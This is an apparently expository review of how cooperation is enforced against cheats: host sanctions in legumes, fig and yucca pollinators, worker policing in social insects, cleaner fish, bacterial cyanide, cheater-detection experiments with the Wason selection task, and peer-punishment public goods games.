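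Some plants may be able to penalise one strain within a shared nodule. Montoya and colleagues found evidence of this in *Acmispon*. Underwood and colleagues found no such sanctions, and suggest that differences between legume species may explain why other studies did. But *Managing Friends and Foes* found such sanctions in peas, and species differences can't explain why its results disagree with theirs. The sanctions in peas weakened when aphids attacked the plant.

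### Fig wasps, yucca moths and root fungi

Fig trees and yuccas depend on insects whose larvae eat some of their seeds. A female fig wasp enters a fig, pollinates its flowers and lays eggs in some of them. A yucca moth pollinates the flowers in which it lays its eggs. An insect cheats if it lays eggs without pollinating, and a moth can also exploit the plant by laying too many. The plant can't stop an insect from laying eggs, but it can drop the flower or fruit, which kills the larvae. According to Westhoek and colleagues, these plants selectively abort flowers that have received too many eggs or too little pollen.

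When a yucca aborts a flower, every larva inside dies, so this penalty can be harsher than the one soybeans impose on rhizobia. However, a yucca moth that spreads its eggs over several flowers may lose only some of its offspring.

In 2010, Charlotte Jandér and Allen Herre compared how strongly fig trees sanction wasps that fail to pollinate, across six pairs of fig and wasp species. Some of the wasps pollinate actively, which takes time and energy, while others carry pollen passively with little effort. Wasps that failed to pollinate had fewer offspring than those that did in all the actively pollinated fig species, but not in the passively pollinated ones. In the wild, Jandér and Herre found wasps without pollen only among the active pollinators, and these cheats were rarer in species whose trees imposed stronger sanctions.

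Both patterns fit the deterrence condition. Where pollination takes the wasp almost no effort, it gains little by cheating, so no penalty is needed. Among wasps that must put effort into pollinating, cheats are rarer where the penalty is larger. But six pairs of species is a small sample, and related species may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the penalty. The gain from cheating could also differ between species, and Jandér and Herre did not measure it.

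Many plants also trade carbon for phosphorus with *mycorrhizal fungi*, which live in and around their roots. A plant can have several fungal partners, and a fungus can connect several plants, so each side can favour its better partners. Kiers and colleagues reported in 2011 that barrel medick gave more carbon to more cooperative fungi, and that the fungi gave more phosphorus to roots that supplied more carbon.

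Other exchanges between plants and fungi are much less equal. In 2012, Florian Walder and colleagues grew flax and sorghum on a shared fungal network. The flax contributed little carbon but received up to 94% of the nitrogen and phosphorus that the network supplied. The sorghum contributed most of the carbon, yet its growth hardly suffered. If the carbon was surplus, the sorghum would have gained little by withholding it.

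### Did sanctions evolve to punish cheats?

In 2010, Glen Weyl, Megan Frederickson and colleagues argued that biologists had mistaken *partner fidelity feedback* for punishment. In this kind of feedback, a cheat loses because it has harmed its partner, without any response aimed at cheating. They used the economic theory of employment contracts to compare this explanation with host sanctions, which they defined as punishment that hosts have evolved to impose on cheats even though it also harms the hosts. Their model implied that such punishment was unlikely to evolve from scratch, and they concluded that the published data on legumes and yuccas fitted feedback better.

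Feedback can work within a single plant. Plants often grow more roots where the soil is rich and drop damaged fruits. A plant that invests most in its productive parts would also starve a nodule that supplied no nitrogen, even if rhizobia had never evolved to cheat. Only the unproductive nodule would lose out, so cooperators on the same plant would not suffer equally. The half-root and single-nodule experiments rule out feedback through the plant's general health, but not this kind, so they can't settle the dispute.

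Kiers and other researchers replied in 2011 that host sanctions, as biologists use the term, need not involve any loss to the host. Westhoek and colleagues similarly write that sanctioning can evolve only if it saves the plant resources. On that view, the second-order free-rider problem does not arise, because a plant benefits directly from cutting off a useless nodule. Much of the dispute is therefore about definitions. The remaining disagreement is over whether cheating shaped the plant's response or the response already existed for other reasons.

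Underwood and Poole consider a simple form of feedback in which nodules draw in carbon according to how much energy they use. Such a system would reward bacteria that fixed no nitrogen and spent their energy on multiplying. It is also hard to reconcile with the argon experiments, because nitrogenase, the enzyme that fixes nitrogen, continues to use energy in argon. The fig study gives some support to the idea that cheating shaped the response, since only the trees whose wasps could gain by cheating imposed sanctions.

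Experiments with fertiliser suggest that the response also depends on how much the plant needs its partners. Chen and colleagues gave extra nitrogen to barrel medick plants with rhizobia that fixed nitrogen normally. The plants' nodules became pale even though the bacteria had not cheated, just as nodules did when the bacteria fixed nothing. Kiers and colleagues found that adding nitrate to soybeans made the penalty for poor fixation more severe.

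## Studies of policing in animal and microbial societies

A legume benefits directly when it stops feeding a useless nodule. But in a colony of insects or bacteria, the enforcers belong to the same group as the cheaters, and the other members share the benefits. Biologists have studied this policing most closely in honeybees and their relatives.

### Workers that destroy each other's eggs

In many species of bees, wasps and ants, workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker cheats the colony if she stops working and leaves the others to raise her sons. In 1989, Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher reported that honeybee workers kill eggs laid by other workers. Biologists call this *worker policing* and have since found it in several other species. In some species the queen also destroys workers' eggs.

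Oi, Brown and colleagues (2020) explain in *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* that queens of the common wasp carry chemical signs of fertility on their bodies and mark their eggs with them. This lets workers recognise and destroy the eggs that other workers lay.

A worker gains from policing if she is more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. She is related to the queen's sons, her brothers, by 0.25, and to a nephew by half her relatedness to his mother. If the queen mated with one male, workers are related to each other by 0.75 and to nephews by 0.375, so they should prefer nephews to brothers. Honeybee queens mate with about ten males, which lowers workers' relatedness to each other to about 0.3 and to nephews to about 0.15. A honeybee worker who destroys another worker's egg therefore makes room for a closer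 relative. Selection can favour this behaviour even if the worker has no offspring of her own.

Ratnieks and Wenseleers (2008), in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, report that across 90 species of ants, bees and wasps, workers' sons make up 0.14% of adult males where workers are more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% where they are more closely related to each other's. But policing also occurs in some species whose queens mate once, so relatedness can't be the only reason for it. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, argue that biologists had neglected another benefit of policing, which is that it limits the productivity a colony loses when its workers lay eggs.

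The gain from laying depends on how many other workers lay. A few layers can replace many of the colony's males with their own sons. As more workers lay, each gets a smaller share of the males and the colony has fewer workers left to raise them. In Ratnieks and Wenseleers' model without policing, the two effects balance when the share of workers laying eggs is

(relatedness to sons − relatedness to other males) / (relatedness to sisters + relatedness to sons).

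The model weights relatedness by how much each sex contributes to later generations. This sets a worker's relatedness to her sons at 1, and makes her relatedness to nephews the same as to sisters. The model predicts that the share of workers laying eggs will be 0.25/1.75, or 14%, if the queen mated once, and 0.7/1.3, or 54%, in honeybees. But in real honeybee colonies with a queen, fewer than one worker in a thousand lays eggs.

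### Comparing ten species

If policing explains this restraint, fewer workers should lay eggs in species that police more effectively. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) tested this prediction in nine wasp species and the honeybee. They defined the effectiveness of policing as 1 minus the survival of workers' eggs relative to queens' eggs. For example, if 2% of workers' eggs and 80% of the queen's eggs survive, policing is 97.5% effective. This measure accounts for queens' eggs destroyed by mistake, so workers who destroyed both kinds of egg at the same rate would score zero.

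Estimates of relative survival came from trials that tracked worker-laid and queen-laid eggs for about a day, or from comparisons of workers' share of male eggs with their share of adult males. The two methods agreed closely in the four species that had both. Dissection showed which workers had active ovaries, the measure of egg-laying in the table.

| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers laying, queen present | Workers laying, no queen |
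|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wasp | 0.46 | 100% | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94.1% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Median wasp | 0.71 | 92.6% | 5.7% | 11.3% |
| Tree wasp | 0.68 | 92.2% | 9.3% | 14.3% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| Red wasp | 0.58 | 72.3% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
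| Asian paper wasp | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

In colonies with a queen, the correlation between policing and egg-laying by workers was −0.94, and it remained strong after Wenseleers and Ratnieks allowed for the species' shared ancestry. If workers refrained from laying only to help their relatives, fewer would lay in species whose workers are more closely related. Instead, more workers laid in those species when the colony had a queen, and fewer did so only in colonies without one, where policing stops.

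The comparison covers only ten species, and part of the correlation could arise because workers can check eggs more thoroughly when few workers lay. Losing the queen also changes more than the amount of policing. A colony without a queen raises a last batch of males and then dies, so its workers have less to lose by laying. In Norwegian and Saxon wasps, about the same share of workers lay with or without a queen, although policing destroys most of their eggs when she is present.

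Policing destroys a worker's egg, which removes her gain from laying it but doesn't harm her further. She also loses the value of the work she could have done instead, whether or not the egg survives. In honeybees, laying is unprofitable if this lost work is worth more than 1.6% of the benefit from an egg that escapes policing. In paper wasps, the threshold is about 59%. Biologists measured the detection rate, or something close to it, but inferred the gain and the value of the lost work from relatedness. The honeybee case is therefore stronger evidence that reliable detection sustains cooperation than that a penalty larger than the gain does.

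Natural selection favours workers who don't waste effort on eggs that others will destroy. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When Resistance Is Useless*, call this restraint *acquiescence*. Selection also favours workers who avoid detection. Workers of the Cape honeybee lay eggs in other honeybees' colonies and escape policing, possibly by copying the chemical signature of queens' eggs. Dwarf honeybee workers lay in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing.

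Even killing cheaters can fail to deter cheating, as in *Melipona* stingless bees. Their queens and workers grow in identical sealed cells, so workers can't control which larvae become queens by limiting their food, as honeybee workers do. Up to 20% of females develop into queens, although a colony needs only one or two a year, and the workers soon kill the rest. Ratnieks and Wenseleers' model predicts that 20% should become queens when relatedness is the only restraint. A few extra queens survive to head colonies, and a female who became a worker would usually have few or no offspring anyway. In evolutionary terms, a queen that is killed therefore loses little beyond the help she would have given her relatives as a worker.

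### Cleaner fish and their partners

The cleaner wrasse, *Labroides dimidiatus*, eats parasites off other reef fish, known as its clients, but it prefers their mucus, and eating that counts as cheating. *Arginine Vasotocin Regulation of Interspecific Cooperative Behaviour in a Cleaner Fish* explains that clients jolt when a cleaner bites them, so observers can use jolts to measure cheating. Cleaners and clients meet often enough that a cleaner can lose future meals by cheating. Individuals of one rabbitfish species visit cleaners an average of 144 times a day.

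Ratnieks and Wenseleers list three ways clients respond to cheating: avoiding cleaners they have seen cheat others, leaving for another cleaner, or chasing the cheat. After a chase, cleaners cooperate more and are less likely to eat mucus. However, not every client can switch cleaners. *Sex differences in the cognitive abilities of a sex-changing fish species* distinguishes visitors, who can reach several cleaners' territories, from residents, who can reach only one.

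Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter tested two of these responses in 2005 with plastic plates in place of clients. The plates held fish flakes and prawn, which cleaners prefer. When a cleaner ate prawn, the experimenters used a lever to either pull the plate away or chase the cleaner with it. Cleaners learned to eat more flakes under both treatments, so either penalty, losing a meal or being chased, can change a cleaner's behaviour.

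Cleaners also punish each other. A male often inspects clients with a smaller female. If either bites, the client leaves, so the cheat gets the mucus and its partner loses the rest of the meal. *The Neurobiology of Mutualistic Behavior* reports that males may chase females who cheat, and that pairs usually give better service than single cleaners, mainly because the females cheat less. According to *Sex differences in the cognitive abilities of a sex-changing fish species*, males and females bite at similar rates when they clean alone, which suggests that the male's presence restrains the female. In 2010, Nichola Raihani, Grutter and Bshary used plates to show that females cooperated more after males punished them, which gave the males more to eat.

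*Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see* (2021) tested whether females cheat more when their male partner can't see them. The experimenters offered each female a plate of 12 flake items and 2 prawn items, and removed it as soon as she ate prawn. A female who ate all the flakes first could get 13 items, while one who started with prawn got only one. The male watched through a clear partition or waited behind an opaque one, and the experimenters released him after she cheated. According to the title, the fish were sensitive to what their partners could see.

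Females may also behave differently with partners they know. *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males* (2012) considers why a male might treat a familiar female more leniently. If each one's reproductive success depends on the other's, harming her also harms him.

The researchers controlled detection of cheating in these experiments and recorded how often males attacked. They did not measure how much a chase reduces a female's survival or reproduction. The cleaners' preference for prawn shows that cheating is tempting, but not how much they gain from it on the reef. That gain may also vary with hunger, since *The interplay between satiation and temptation* (2025) finds that satiation and temptation both affect the service cleaners give. The experiments show that penalties reduce cheating, but not by how much the penalty exceeds the gain.

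Male cleaner fish punish cheating partners in the strict sense that Raihani and Bshary (2019) adopt in *Punishment: one tool, many uses*: a partner cheats, the victim accepts a temporary loss to harm the cheat, and the cheat then cooperates more with the punisher. The male recovers this loss through better meals, so he doesn't face the second-order free-rider problem found in models of costly punishment.

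### Cyanide in bacterial colonies

When the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* grows on casein, a milk protein, its cells secrete an enzyme that breaks the protein into pieces. *A Metabolic Trade-Off Modulates Policing of Social Cheaters* (2018) notes that any cell can absorb these pieces, whether or not it makes the enzyme. The cells coordinate production by *quorum sensing*. Each releases a chemical signal, and when enough builds up, a protein called LasR switches on the genes for the enzyme.

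A mutant without a working LasR doesn't make the enzyme but still feeds on the protein that other cells digest. According to *Collaboration between a temperate phage and Pseudomonas aeruginosa quorum sensing* (2025), these mutants emerge when researchers transfer the bacteria to fresh casein broth every day, and they reach about 25–40% of the population. Because they don't take over, biologists have looked for something that holds them back.

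In 2015, Meizhen Wang and colleagues proposed that cooperators poison cheats with cyanide. The protein LasR switches on both cooperation and cyanide production, and the researchers thought that cells also needed it to switch on their resistance to cyanide. A mutant that lost LasR would then stop cooperating and lose its protection at the same time. Cooperators would not need to identify the cheats, since the cyanide could spread everywhere and harm only cells without LasR.

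Smith, Cozart and colleagues (2019), in *Bacterial Cheaters Evade Punishment by Cyanide*, tested whether cyanide punishes cheaters. They mixed LasR mutants with cooperators at a ratio of 1 to 99, using either normal cooperators or ones that could not make cyanide. In both mixtures, the mutants grew faster than the cooperators over 24 hours, and cyanide made no significant difference to their advantage. The team detected no cyanide in well-aired cultures like those of the original study. It built up when they reduced the air supply, but the mutants still did equally well.

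Cooperators grew at the same rate with and without cyanide production, so slower growth from making cyanide wasn't hiding its effect on the cheats. Smith and colleagues then added cyanide to separate cultures in a medium where cells didn't need the shared enzyme. The cyanide slowed normal cells and LasR mutants equally, while a strain without the main resistance genes grew very poorly. Cyanide itself switches on the most responsive resistance genes, so the mutants are protected without LasR.

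Smith and colleagues suggest another reason the mutants stop spreading. Useful mutations are more likely to arise in the more common type, which at first is the cooperators. For example, some cooperators evolve to absorb more of the digested protein.

The dispute has continued. *Conditional quorum-sensing induction of a cyanide-insensitive terminal oxidase stabilizes cooperating populations* (2019) attributes stable cooperation to a resistance gene under quorum-sensing control, and the 2025 paper still describes LasR mutants as sensitive to cyanide. Smith and colleagues ran their mixed cultures for at most three days, so they can't exclude an effect that appears only after longer evolution. But they measured the cheats' advantage as well as the penalty, and found a clear advantage and no penalty.

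### How common is punishment?

Riehl and Frederickson (2016), in *Cheating and punishment in cooperative animal societies*, doubt that cheating usually benefits animals enough to need punishing. They count a behaviour as cheating only if it gives the cheat more reproductive success than cooperators and reduces its partners' success. They reviewed studies of social insects and cooperatively breeding vertebrates, and concluded that both cheating and punishment are probably rarer than biologists suppose. Uncooperative animals usually do worse than cooperators, even when they aren't punished. When cheating does benefit the cheat, it often does so only while cheats are rare, which limits its spread even without punishment.

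Washington State University describes a literature search by Porter and colleagues that found little evidence of cheats in cooperation between species, though many studies had not collected the data needed to identify them. *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* reports that some researchers prefer the word "harassment" to "punishment", because an attack may change the target's behaviour at once without any clear long-term effect.

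Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, reach a very different conclusion from a wider range of evidence. They define enforcement as any action that evolved at least partly to reduce selfish behaviour within a cooperative alliance. This includes worker policing, choosing better partners, silencing selfish genes, and the self-destruction of damaged cells that might become cancerous. In mathematical models of such systems, selfishness undermined cooperation when enforcement was absent, and enforcement evolved under a wide range of conditions. High costs made enforcement less likely or less effective.

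Much of the disagreement comes from this definition. Ågren and colleagues count leaving a bad partner as enforcing cooperation, but it meets the strict definition of punishment only if leaving involves a temporary loss and the partner later cooperates more. Engelhardt and Taborsky objected that such a broad term is unhelpful and mixes behaviour that helps a partner with behaviour that harms one. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2020) rejected both criticisms in their reply. They accept in their original paper that enforcement isn't always the main reason for cooperation.

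Biologists disagree more substantially about what to infer when they see no punishment. Ågren and colleagues argue that the most effective enforcement is the hardest to observe, because few individuals challenge it. Cant (2010), in *The role of threats in animal cooperation*, likewise suggests that hidden threats promote cooperation in some animals, but notes that they seem ineffective in others. Riehl and Frederickson would expect equally little punishment if cheating brought no net benefit. Observation alone can't distinguish these explanations, but an experimenter can prevent an animal from helping and see how the others respond.

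Experiments on whether animals punish partners that fail to help have given mixed results. In one cited by Ågren and colleagues, breeding male superb fairy-wrens punished helpers that the researchers had kept from helping. In *No evidence for punishment in communally nursing female house mice* (2017), mothers did not punish partners that had been absent for 4 or 12 hours. The mouse study suggests that punishment may evolve more easily where a dominant animal can attack without risking retaliation.

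In the cichlid fish *Neolamprologus pulcher*, subordinate helpers live in the territory of a breeding pair. Naef and Taborsky (2020) manipulated two kinds of help separately in *Commodity-specific punishment for experimentally induced defection in cooperatively breeding fish* and found that different mechanisms regulated them. Naef (2020) found that punishment controls helpers' defence against egg predators but not against predators of the fish themselves. *Coercion promotes alloparental care in cooperative breeders* (Zöttl, Schreier and Taborsky, 2023) concludes that coercion increases helpers' care of the young.

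*Nepotism mediates enforced cooperation in asymmetric negotiations* (García-Ruiz and Taborsky, 2024) reports that breeders let helpers stay only if they contributed, but required less from relatives. These experiments strengthen the evidence for punishment in this species. To show that the penalty exceeds the gain, researchers would also need to compare the lifetime reproduction of punished and unpunished idle helpers.

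## Experiments on whether people are specially good at spotting cheaters

People can punish cheating only after someone notices it. Psychologists have mostly used a card puzzle to study how people detect cheating. Some conclude from the results that natural selection has given the human mind a procedure specialised for catching cheats.

### The Wason selection task

Peter Wason devised the puzzle in 1966 to study logical reasoning. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, T, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with an A on one side has a 4 on the other. The player must turn over only the cards that could break the rule.

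The answer is A and 7. The A breaks the rule if its other side isn't a 4, and the 7 breaks it if its other side is an A. The T can't break the rule because the rule is only about cards with an A, and the 4 can't break it whatever letter is on its other side. *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* reports that typically about 10% of people choose correctly. Most choose the A alone or the A and the 4.

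Now suppose each card represents a customer in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 20.

| Abstract card | Bar card | In general terms | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Drinking beer | Took the benefit | Yes |
| T | Drinking cola | Did not take the benefit | No |
| 4 | Aged 25 | Met the requirement | No |
| 7 | Aged 16 | Did not meet the requirement | Yes |

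According to *Reason and less*, accuracy rises from about 6% when the rule is about letters and numbers to about 80% when it is about a drinking age. The psychologist Leda Cosmides calls the drinking-age rule a *social contract*, meaning a rule of the form "if you take the benefit, you must pay the cost". The cost can be any requirement, such as being old enough.

But the bar rule is also familiar, so people might solve it by remembering under-age drinkers, without reasoning about cheating. Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, therefore invented rules that her participants could never have met. One was that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. In one story, cassava root was a rationed luxury that a man had to earn the right to eat. In another, the same rule only described who ate what, perhaps because tattooed men lived where cassava was available. The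 table shows the share of participants who chose the two correct cards in two experiments, each with 24 Harvard students.

| Type of rule | Experiment with a tribal law | Experiment with a private deal |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar social contract | 75% | 71% |
| Unfamiliar description | 21% | 25% |
| Familiar description, about transport | 46% | 38% |
| Letters and numbers | 25% | 29% |

Familiarity can't explain these results, since participants did better with a strange social contract than with an ordinary rule about transport. But social contracts might simply help people reason logically. Cosmides tested this by switching the two halves of the rule, so that it became "if a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root". Logically, only a tattooed man who doesn't eat cassava breaks this rule, so the correct cards are the tattooed man and the man eating something else. But the possible cheats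 are still the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo.

When the rule was a switched law, 67% of participants chose the two cards representing possible cheats, and 4% chose the logically correct cards. When it was a switched private deal, 75% chose the possible cheats and nobody chose the logically correct cards. Almost nobody chose those same two cards when the rule was not a social contract. Participants were therefore looking for people who had taken a benefit without earning it, even when logic required them to choose other cards.

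Which cases readers check also depends on whose side they take. Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug used the rule that a former employee who gets a pension must have worked for the firm for at least ten years. Almost all the readers who took the employer's side checked the pensioners and the people with short service. Most of those who took the employees' side checked the people with long service and those without a pension, which would expose a cheating employer.

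### The argument for a specialised procedure

Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby explain these results by an argument from evolution, which has four steps:

1. Human ancestors exchanged food, help and other benefits for long enough to affect how the mind evolved. Cosmides and Tooby (2015), in *Adaptations for Reasoning About Social Exchange*, put the practice at least as far back as the origin of the genus *Homo*.
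2. Exchange can evolve only if those who cooperate can detect cheats and direct their future help elsewhere. Anyone who kept helping cheats would bear the cost of exchange without the benefit.
3. General logic is a poor tool for this job. As the switched rules show, it can direct attention to people who could not have cheated.
4. Natural selection therefore favoured a procedure that represents a deal as a benefit and a requirement, and then searches for anyone who took the benefit without meeting the requirement.

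Models of repeated games support the second step, since partners can't withdraw cooperation from cheaters they never notice. But the models don't require a separate mental procedure for noticing them. A person with good general intelligence could work out that someone who took the food and gave nothing back is a bad partner. Cosmides and Tooby reply that this alternative is usually too vague to test, and that the testable versions fail to predict the results. Cosmides acknowledged in 1989 that her experiments did not test where the procedure came from.

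### Cheats and people who make mistakes

If the ability to spot cheaters evolved to identify bad partners, it should be more sensitive to deliberate cheating than to accidents, because a careless partner may still be worth keeping. A person who only wanted to recover losses would look for both. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010) tested this in *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence*, using a rule that only children living in Dover City could attend its excellent high school. Participants had to check whether four volunteers had followed the rule when assigning pupils.

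When the volunteers were mothers who might have cheated for their own children, 68% of participants chose the correct cards. When the volunteers were angry with their supervisor and wanted to cause chaos, 45% did. When they were absent-minded elderly women who might have made mistakes, only 27% did.

A further experiment separately varied whether the volunteers in the story intended to break the rule, whether they would benefit, and whether they could easily do it. Some stories replaced the pupils' names with code numbers to make cheating harder. About 64% of participants chose correctly when all three conditions were true, 46% when two were, and 26% when one or none was. When the story presented any violation as an innocent mistake, only 41% chose correctly, even if a mother would benefit from breaking the rule.

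These differences fit the hypothesis, but the stories may have changed the task in another way. An absent-minded volunteer could also send a Dover child to the wrong school. This mistake doesn't break the rule, but a conscientious supervisor would want to catch it, and a participant who turned over extra cards to check for it would count as wrong.

### Brain injury, culture and childhood

People also do well at spotting breaches of safety rules, such as a rule that anyone working with toxic gas must wear a mask. Forgetting a mask is not cheating, so Cosmides and colleagues propose a second specialised procedure for precautions. They cite as evidence a 2004 study by Laurence Fiddick, which found that people detect accidental breaches of safety rules as easily as deliberate ones, which makes sense if the aim is to find people in danger.

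They also cite evidence that brain damage can impair reasoning about exchange while sparing reasoning about precautions. The best-known case is R.M., a patient whom Valerie Stone and colleagues described in 2002. If one system handled both kinds of rule, damage to it should affect both. But R.M. is only one patient, and he may have found exchange problems harder than precaution problems. The case for two systems would be much stronger with a patient who had trouble reasoning about precautions but not about exchange.

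Cosmides and Tooby report that the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon, detect cheaters as reliably as adults in market economies. Children can detect them by the age of three or four. These findings make schooling and commerce unlikely explanations for the ability. They are weaker evidence against learning in general, because exchange occurs in every documented culture and small children everywhere have some experience of it. Cosmides and Tooby argue that no known general learning process would produce the ability so early and so uniformly.

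### Three objections

In 1995, Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto offered an explanation based on *relevance*, in which people choose cards according to what the rule and its context bring to mind. A rule about beer and age suggests an under-age drinker, whereas a rule about an A and a 4 suggests only that letter and number. On this account, participants succeed because they understand the social rule as forbidding a particular combination, without using a special procedure for detecting cheats.

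Cosmides and colleagues reply that their school experiment kept the rule constant and still produced success rates from 26% to 64%. They add that, under relevance theory, a violation should be most relevant when parents intend to cheat and might succeed despite the code numbers, because it would reveal that the safeguard had failed. Only 46% chose correctly in that case. But this prediction is their own reading of the theory, and a defender of it could answer that code numbers make cheating seem unlikely, so fewer people think of it. Without an independent measure of what participants find relevant, the experiment doesn't settle whether relevance explains the results.

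In *Does the selection task detect cheater-detection?*, Sperber and Girotto also object to the method. They argue that researchers have relied so heavily on the four-card task that they have not yet tested the hypothesis. The later experiments by Cosmides and colleagues use the same task, so they don't answer this criticism.

A different objection is that people reason well about permissions and duties of every kind. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that people learn a general scheme for permission, in which anyone who takes an action must meet its precondition, and anyone who hasn't met the precondition must not take the action. Someone applying this scheme would check the cards for people who acted and people who hadn't met the precondition. Those are the right cards for every permission rule, whether or not cheating is possible.

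Cosmides tested this by giving the same school rule two different backgrounds. 75% of participants chose correctly when the school was desirable and living in its district was a burden, compared with 30% when the rule existed only to help officials work out how many teachers each school needed. In the 2010 experiments, a tribal law required people to tie a piece of red volcanic rock to one ankle before going out at night. Of the 25 students who saw this law, 80% chose correctly. The success rate was 52% when the law applied to staying at home and 44% when it applied to taking out the rubbish. If people were using a general scheme for reasoning about permission, they should do equally well on all three versions.

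The third objection is that the descriptive and social versions are different logical tasks. A single biologist who hates camping disproves the claim that all biologists enjoy it, but an under-age drinker doesn't disprove a drinking law. Someone given a description may therefore be checking whether the rule is true, while someone given a law is checking whether anyone has broken it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor similarly argued that a law states outright what it requires, which makes breaches easier to look for.

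Cosmides asked for violations in every version, which removes part of the difference between them. The comparisons between permission rules remove more of it, because every rule in them is a requirement. In the first two experiments, students did better on social contracts than on descriptions with similarly unfamiliar terms by 46 to 54 percentage points, but the advantage over other permission rules was only about 24 to 45 points. The groups of students differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable. They suggest that part of the original advantage came from the type of rule and that the possibility of cheating accounts for much of the rest.

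### Remembering and recognising cheats

A group that punishes cheats by refusing them future help must also remember who cheated. *Adaptive Memory* cites studies in which people remembered the faces and names of cheats unusually well. *Trustworthy Tricksters* describes evidence that this reflects a general tendency to remember whoever violates expectations, rather than another specialised ability. People remember cheats well where most people cooperate, but in games with very little cooperation they remember trustworthy players particularly well.

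This general tendency could still help sustain cooperation. When cheaters are rare, members who remember them know whom to refuse to help, and when cheaters are common, it is easier to remember the few people worth helping.

Recognising a cheater before they cheat is much harder. *Adaptive Memory* notes that the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, responds more to faces that look untrustworthy. This reaction doesn't show that people with such faces cheat more.

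Even a real ability to read faces could be too weak to justify penalties. Suppose people correctly identify 60% of both cheats and cooperators by sight. In a population of 20 cheats and 80 cooperators, they would suspect 12 cheats and 32 cooperators. An authority that fined every suspect would have to charge more than 60 tokens to deter the free rider who gains 12 in the public goods game. Each cooperator would then lose about 24 tokens a round on average, twice what full cooperation adds to each member's income. The same judgement would be more useful for choosing partners. Among the 56 people who looked honest, 14% would be cheats, compared with 20% in the population.

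### Why success with cards is not a detection rate

When 75% of participants solve a social-contract puzzle, that figure is the share who know where to look for cheats when asked to check, not the share of cheats that people catch. In the puzzle, every card is accurate, participants lose nothing by turning one over, and anyone who chooses the right two will find every cheat among the four.

Real groups often lack such records. Suppose one member of the four-member public goods group keeps all 20 tokens and the others see only the total. Each contributor can tell that someone cheated but must guess which of the other three it was, so about two in three guesses would hit another contributor, however well the members reason about rules. A large enough penalty could still deter a lone free rider, because nobody pays it when everyone contributes. The chance of detection, which determines how large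 the penalty must be, depends here on whether the group can see individual contributions.

Intentions are harder still to observe. Barrett, Cosmides and Tooby (2010), in *Coevolution of cooperation, causal cognition and mindreading*, suggest that this difficulty explains why reciprocal help between unrelated animals is so rare, even though models show that it is stable when cooperators can find one another. In the school experiments, by contrast, the stories told participants whether to suspect cheating or honest mistakes. A real cheat has good reason to claim that a violation was a mistake, and the experiments suggest that people who believe the claim will check less carefully.

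## Laboratory experiments in which group members punish each other

In the card puzzles, participants looked for possible cheats but didn't have to do anything about them. Economists have studied how people respond to cheats through experiments on *peer punishment*, in which group members see who contributed and can then pay to penalise one another. Most of these experiments show every member's contribution accurately, but they vary in how much members spend on punishing, whom they punish and how much the target loses.

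Many studies add punishment to the four-member public goods game from the earlier examples, in which each member gets 20 tokens a round. A round then has three steps:

1. Each member decides how much to contribute without knowing what the others will do.
2. The computer shows every member what each of the others contributed, without names.
3. Members can spend tokens to reduce each other's income. They then learn how much they lost in total, but usually not who took it.

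Punishment makes the group poorer in that round, because the tokens spent on punishing and the tokens taken from the target both disappear. As in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, purely selfish members who expected the others to be selfish too would never cooperate. They would also never pay to punish.

### The first experiments

Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner published an early experiment of this kind in 1992. Their participants shared a common resource, and each token spent on a fine took two or four tokens from the target. Participants punished more often when punishing took fewer of their own tokens. Engelmann and Nikiforakis list the study among those in which groups often earned less when members could punish. The groups stayed together for an unknown number of rounds and members could recognise one another, so a punisher might have hoped to benefit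 later if the cheat reformed.

Fehr and Gächter reshuffled some of their groups every round to remove this motive. The other groups stayed together, but the computer shuffled the display so that nobody could track another member from round to round. They ran the experiment in 1996 with 112 students, who played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in varying order.

| Groups | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment | Last round without punishment | Last round with punishment |
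|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed for ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Members of fixed groups played both with and without punishment. In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of them contributed all 20 tokens, while 53% contributed nothing in the last round without it. Fehr and Gächter also ran sessions in which no two people met twice. Contributions and punishments were similar to those in groups that changed at random, so people were not punishing only to make future partners contribute more.

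Anger may explain why people pay to punish. Fehr and Gächter asked 33 other people to imagine meeting a group member who had contributed 2 tokens. Their anger averaged 5.7 out of 7 when the rest of the group had contributed between 14 and 18 tokens, and 3.8 when the rest had contributed between 3 and 7.

### How the penalties compared with the gain

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, group members bought punishment points, each of which cut the target's income for that round by 10%. A free rider whose three partners contribute everything earns 44 tokens. If each partner spends one token on one point, the free rider loses 13.2 tokens, slightly more than the 12 gained by cheating.

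Members usually punished large shortfalls much harder than that. In the fixed groups, people who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the average of the others received 6.8 punishment points on average. Someone earning 44 tokens would lose about 30 of them, or two and a half times the gain.

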